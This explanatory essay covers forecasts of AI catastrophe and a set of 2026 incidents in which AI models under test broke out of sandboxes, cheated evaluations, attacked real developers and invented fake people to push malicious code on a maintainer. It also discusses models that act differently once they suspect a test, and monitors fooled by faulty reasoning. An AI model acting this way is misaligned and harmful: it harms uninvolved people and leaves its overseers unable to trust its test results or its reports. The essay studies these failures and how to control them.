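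The cyberwar comparison also works better for some AI dangers than for others. Catastrophic cyberwar has not happened, partly because the governments capable of it preferred to use their access for spying and feared retaliation. The same restraint should apply to governments with powerful AI, so the record is a fair guide to how states might misuse it. It is less reassuring about an AI system that nobody controls and that has no country to protect from retaliation.

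### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most systematic attempt to estimate the odds is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later advised IST on its survey. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and then read what other teams had written. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for the two AI questions come from the AI specialists.

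| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9 percent | 20 percent |
| Extinction from any cause | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1 percent | 12 percent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction, which fits RAND's point about the last few thousand people. The organizers were most surprised by how little anybody changed their mind. After months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, the two groups remained nearly as far apart as at the start.

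There are reasons to distrust both groups. People who choose to study a danger tend to be those who already find it alarming. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, such as who will win an election, and nobody has a track record at predicting the next 75 years. Estimates also depend heavily on how people are asked to answer. When the institute surveyed members of the public, the median estimate for extinction by AI was about 2 percent among those who answered in percentages. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "one in" some number, and their median was about one in 30 million. If a change of format can shift an estimate that far, most people probably have no firm number in mind.

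In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But people who did better on the short-term questions were as worried about extinction as the rest, so the results could not show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

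The superforecasters badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and they should probably raise their estimate of extinction somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. They may not need to raise it by a lot, since a follow-up project suggests that speed was not the main source of disagreement. The institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spend about eight weeks on the question. Both groups already thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly everything by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen once it did. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25 percent to 20, while the skeptics' went from 0.1 percent to 0.12.

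The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Many of the skeptics therefore accepted that AI might eventually lead to a very bad outcome, but they expected it to take much longer, giving people more chances to respond.

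The project also looked for events that could change people's minds before 2030. The most informative question for both sides was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap between them, but unlike with extinction, people can check the result and discuss it afterwards.

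## Whether the 2026 incidents show loss of control or ordinary system failure

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government agency disclosed that AI models, while taking tests, had acted against real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Many AI safety researchers considered the incidents an early form of the loss of control they had warned about, while critics considered them experiments that had gone wrong. The incidents don't meet the stricter definitions of loss of control, because people could still stop the models once they noticed. But poor test design doesn't explain everything the models did.

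### What the companies and the institute disclosed

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In Gunitsky's summary, the company's models broke out of a sandbox (a closed testing environment), communicated over secret channels, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Two days after the disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

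Anthropic also reported incidents in which Claude got into other companies' networks. Its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Reuters reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude, on September 9. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

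The best-documented case comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, an agent took action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

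In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of raising the alarm and has found no real-world harm. It has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior it might have missed.

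AISI regained control within an hour, so its incident falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. It is less clear whether the incident meets the European Union's looser definition, which covers losing the ability to direct a model. AISI could have shut Mythos 5 down at any time, but for up to three days nobody was directing it in any useful sense, because nobody knew what it was doing.

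### A weapon off course

Biddle, writing in The Intercept, compares the company tests to a disastrous guided missile demonstration in which people launch the missile and it veers off course. He thinks observers were too quick to see bad intentions in the software. On this view, the incidents belong with the Patriot missile failures and the false report about the Chinese ship.

Security scholars have a well-developed theory of such failures. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents". In a 1993 book, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons, which looked like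 a hard case for it because none had ever exploded by accident.

Sagan found many near misses, including one on the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Commanders had told the pilots that there would be no drills during the crisis, so the pilots assumed that war had begun. They were already moving down the runway when a car raced out to stop them.

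No one involved was reckless. The alarm was a safety device, and the ban on drills was meant to prevent confusion. Sagan concluded that adding safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail.

AISI listed similar causes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Its security team was watching for general security problems but had no monitor built for these tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Most of these choices were common practice among testers. The runs also interacted in the way Perrow described. They were supposed to be independent, but one agent left public messages offering to work with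 others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

If this is the whole explanation, the remedy is better engineering. AISI is tightening control over internet access, building tools to monitor tests as they run, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. In October, AISI (2026) added that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

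However, the missile comparison is imperfect, because a missile that veers off course is no longer heading for its target, while Mythos 5 kept working on its task and departed only from the methods its testers had in mind. The faulty prompt can't fully explain that departure either, since AISI found that agents went out of bounds even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

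### An approved goal and unapproved means

AI safety researchers had predicted something like this. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing machine would break into other computers if it was capable enough and nobody took precautions, because extra resources help with almost any goal, including winning at chess. His argument assumes only that the machine has a goal and many ways to pursue it, not that it is malicious. Omohundro also expected such a machine to resist being turned off. AISI reported no such resistance, and no agent attacked its own systems or tried to break out of the test environment.

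In August, AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 had believed that the people it targeted were fictional. The model had called them "personas" in its written reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and then continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting, or saying outright, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where its actions could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

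When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With sixteen statements, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A model that attacks one time in eight after an explicit prohibition is alarming. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while facts about the victim had stopped none. The July test contained no such prohibition, which supports the engineers' view. Operators would also normally put an order like this in their instructions to the model, not in a summary of earlier work, and a model might well obey it more reliably there.

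Mythos 5's justifications for its attacks are harder to explain as an ordinary malfunction. For example, the maintainer's project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, though random mistakes should have produced some.

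They call this "motivated reasoning". The phrase makes the model sound a little too human, since nobody has observed a motive. They suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is intended to make it respect limits, may work better when the model answers a direct question than when it is far into a difficult task. AISI could not test that idea because it lacked the necessary details of the training.

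The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a skeptic could reply that the replays prove little. Mythos 5 may have noticed this, answered questions as if the story were true, and acted on its suspicion. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the experiment because it suspected a simulation too often. But Mythos 5 had also called the people in July simulated, and they were real.

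Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models clearly acted against their own answers when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked.

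Anthropic's description of the problem changed as the evidence came in. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the company as saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, the company judged the model's behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in the first account because it put much of the responsibility on testing, but it had no obvious interest in the second.

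### Whether newer models behave better

If the set-up caused the incidents, better isolation should make them rarer, and so should more capable models, which understand instructions better. If the problem lay in the models themselves, a more capable one would find routes that nobody had thought to block. Perrow's theory is less reassuring than the usual engineering view, because connecting more agents to more systems adds the complexity that he thought made accidents unavoidable.

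Anthropic's later models give some reason for optimism, since Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of AISI's replays. However, its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested.

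Awareness that it is being tested can make a model more or less likely to attack. Mythos 5 justified its attacks on the grounds that the people around it were fictional, so attacking them would do no harm. But a model that concludes somebody is checking its behavior would see attacking as a mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a model attacks half the time when it detects no sign of a conduct test and never when it detects one. At first it never detects a sign, so testers record attacks in 50 percent of runs. A later version detects one in 90 percent of runs, and the recorded rate falls to 5 percent, although the model is just as dangerous when it detects none. Regulators met the same problem with Volkswagen, which until 2015 sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's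 engineers did this on purpose, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's models, by contrast, seem to have gotten worse. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Since the other company's models appear to have improved, greater capability alone doesn't seem to determine how often models launch such attacks, and training probably matters a lot.

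Misbehavior by more capable models may also be harder to detect. Companies use automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behavior in one of its incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This resembles the problems Sagan describes. If the same faulty reasoning can mislead both the agent and its monitor, the monitor adds much less protection than it appears to.

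### Why an army is a better comparison than an enemy

Gunitsky applies his doubts about deterring AI to OpenAI's models in July, which had nothing that anyone could threaten to take away. The obvious threat is shutdown, which deters a model only if it anticipates the punishment and values its own continued existence. At least some of the July agents don't seem to have anticipated anything. It also isn't clear what shutdown would mean to a model that somebody can copy to another server almost instantly.

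Gunitsky finds a better match in civil-military relations, the study of how governments control their armed forces. A government needs an army strong enough to win wars, but such an army can also overthrow it. AI presents the same problem because the abilities that make an agent useful would also make its defection dangerous. He draws on the political scientist Peter Feaver, who argued that soldiers' obedience depends partly on whether they expect their superiors to detect and punish disobedience.

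Gunitsky compares sandboxes and other AI safety measures to the precautions dictators take against coups, since both limit what an agent can do. Dictators who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, divide the command, and keep units from sharing information. These precautions make the army less of a threat to the dictator but also worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein ran the Iraqi army this way for much of the war with Iran. He relaxed some of the restrictions after serious defeats, and in 1988 the army fought much better. If the comparison is right, an AI company that is losing to its competitors will be tempted to relax its safety measures.

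Gunitsky's own case against deterrence weakens the analogy. The soldiers Feaver describes obey partly because they fear punishment, so whatever makes a model hard to deter also makes it hard to discipline. Civilian control also depends on shared norms. *Collections* (2025), an essay on the American military, notes that laws restrain armed people only as far as they collectively agree to be restrained. Officers learn to accept that restraint over a whole career, among colleagues who expect it of them. A model has only the norms it learned in training, and AISI's results suggest that it can follow them in a conversation and still break them in the middle of a hard task.

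Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single illegal order or hack can cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because they are made up of many separate officers and soldiers who can refuse to take part. If autonomous systems replaced them, one hack, one plotter at the top or one misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. A dictator can play two generals against each other, but this is harder with two copies of the same model because they are likely to share the same faults.

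Torges looks to nuclear command for remedies. Armies could authenticate every order, limit how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and require more than one party to approve the use of force. Commanders have good reason to want authentication and limits, which protect their own control, but they often resist needing someone else's approval.

AI developers have an advantage over defense ministries because they can give a model thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave and then retrain it, which a ministry can't do with an officer. But these tests are useful only while the model can't distinguish them from real situations.

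### Warning signs and recovery

The incidents bear on two questions in IST's survey. Respondents were divided on whether warning signs would appear before a loss of control, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. When asked whether people could restore safe behavior afterward, 48 percent said it would depend on implementation, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner conclude in their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the people closest to the technology can't agree on whether a loss of control "would even be visible before it mattered".

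There were warning signs before AISI's incident. On July 21, a week before the alarm, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That supports the confident respondents, but AISI also says it was too slow to reconsider whether capable models should have open internet access during tests. The alarm came from general monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers as much as three days after the behavior began. Warning signs can appear without prompting action in time, and the survey question doesn't seem to have covered that possibility.

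Recovery was easy because the agents ran on AISI's own machines, where staff could stop every run. This fits the answer nearly half of IST's respondents gave. If a model had run a copy of itself on computers AISI didn't control, stopping AISI's own runs would not have been enough.

### Who changed their minds

IST's survey closed too early to show how the incidents affected opinion, and it is unclear whether any well-known skeptic in the security field has changed position because of them. The clearest public effect has been that people who usually write about other dangers have taken up AI risk, as in Gunitsky's essay and Michael Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026). Klare, who has written about war and weapons for decades, described possible pathways to human extinction in The Nation at the end of September. Neither essay shows that its author had previously dismissed the danger.

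Slovic and Lin wrote in early October, when the disclosures were well known, but still emphasized AI that misleads leaders without escaping human control. The most detailed reply from a skeptic is *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) by Jake Steckler, a former company commander. Steckler says that the incidents deserve serious concern and that some people in AI safety foresaw what early loss-of-control events would look like. But he thinks their foresight makes it tempting to assume that the rest of their scenario, in which AI overthrows governments by force, will also come true.

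Steckler argues that an AI would have to seize the military's weapons, build its own, or persuade people to stand down. As a commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the whole internet and the power grid. People operate the equipment, keep it physically secure, and mostly keep it offline. Today's "AI-enabled" drones still need crews to launch them. He also doubts the armed forces will hand over control quickly. Some US Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

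This argument is strong for the next few years but weaker over several decades, because the Pentagon has told its forces to become "AI-first" and accept some risk for speed. It also applies less well to persuasion, which doesn't require an AI to control weapons. Mythos 5 tried persuasion in July, and a careful maintainer turned it down. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that a technical barrier would have been more reliable against a more capable agent.

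Steckler advises concentrating on poorly controlled military AI, which he considers an immediate, large-scale danger. He expects many of the remedies to reduce the risk of an AI takeover too, and thinks officials who would dismiss a story about killer robots are more likely to accept these remedies. AISI's new network controls are a small example, since they limit what an agent can reach whether it has misunderstood its task or found a forbidden way to complete it.
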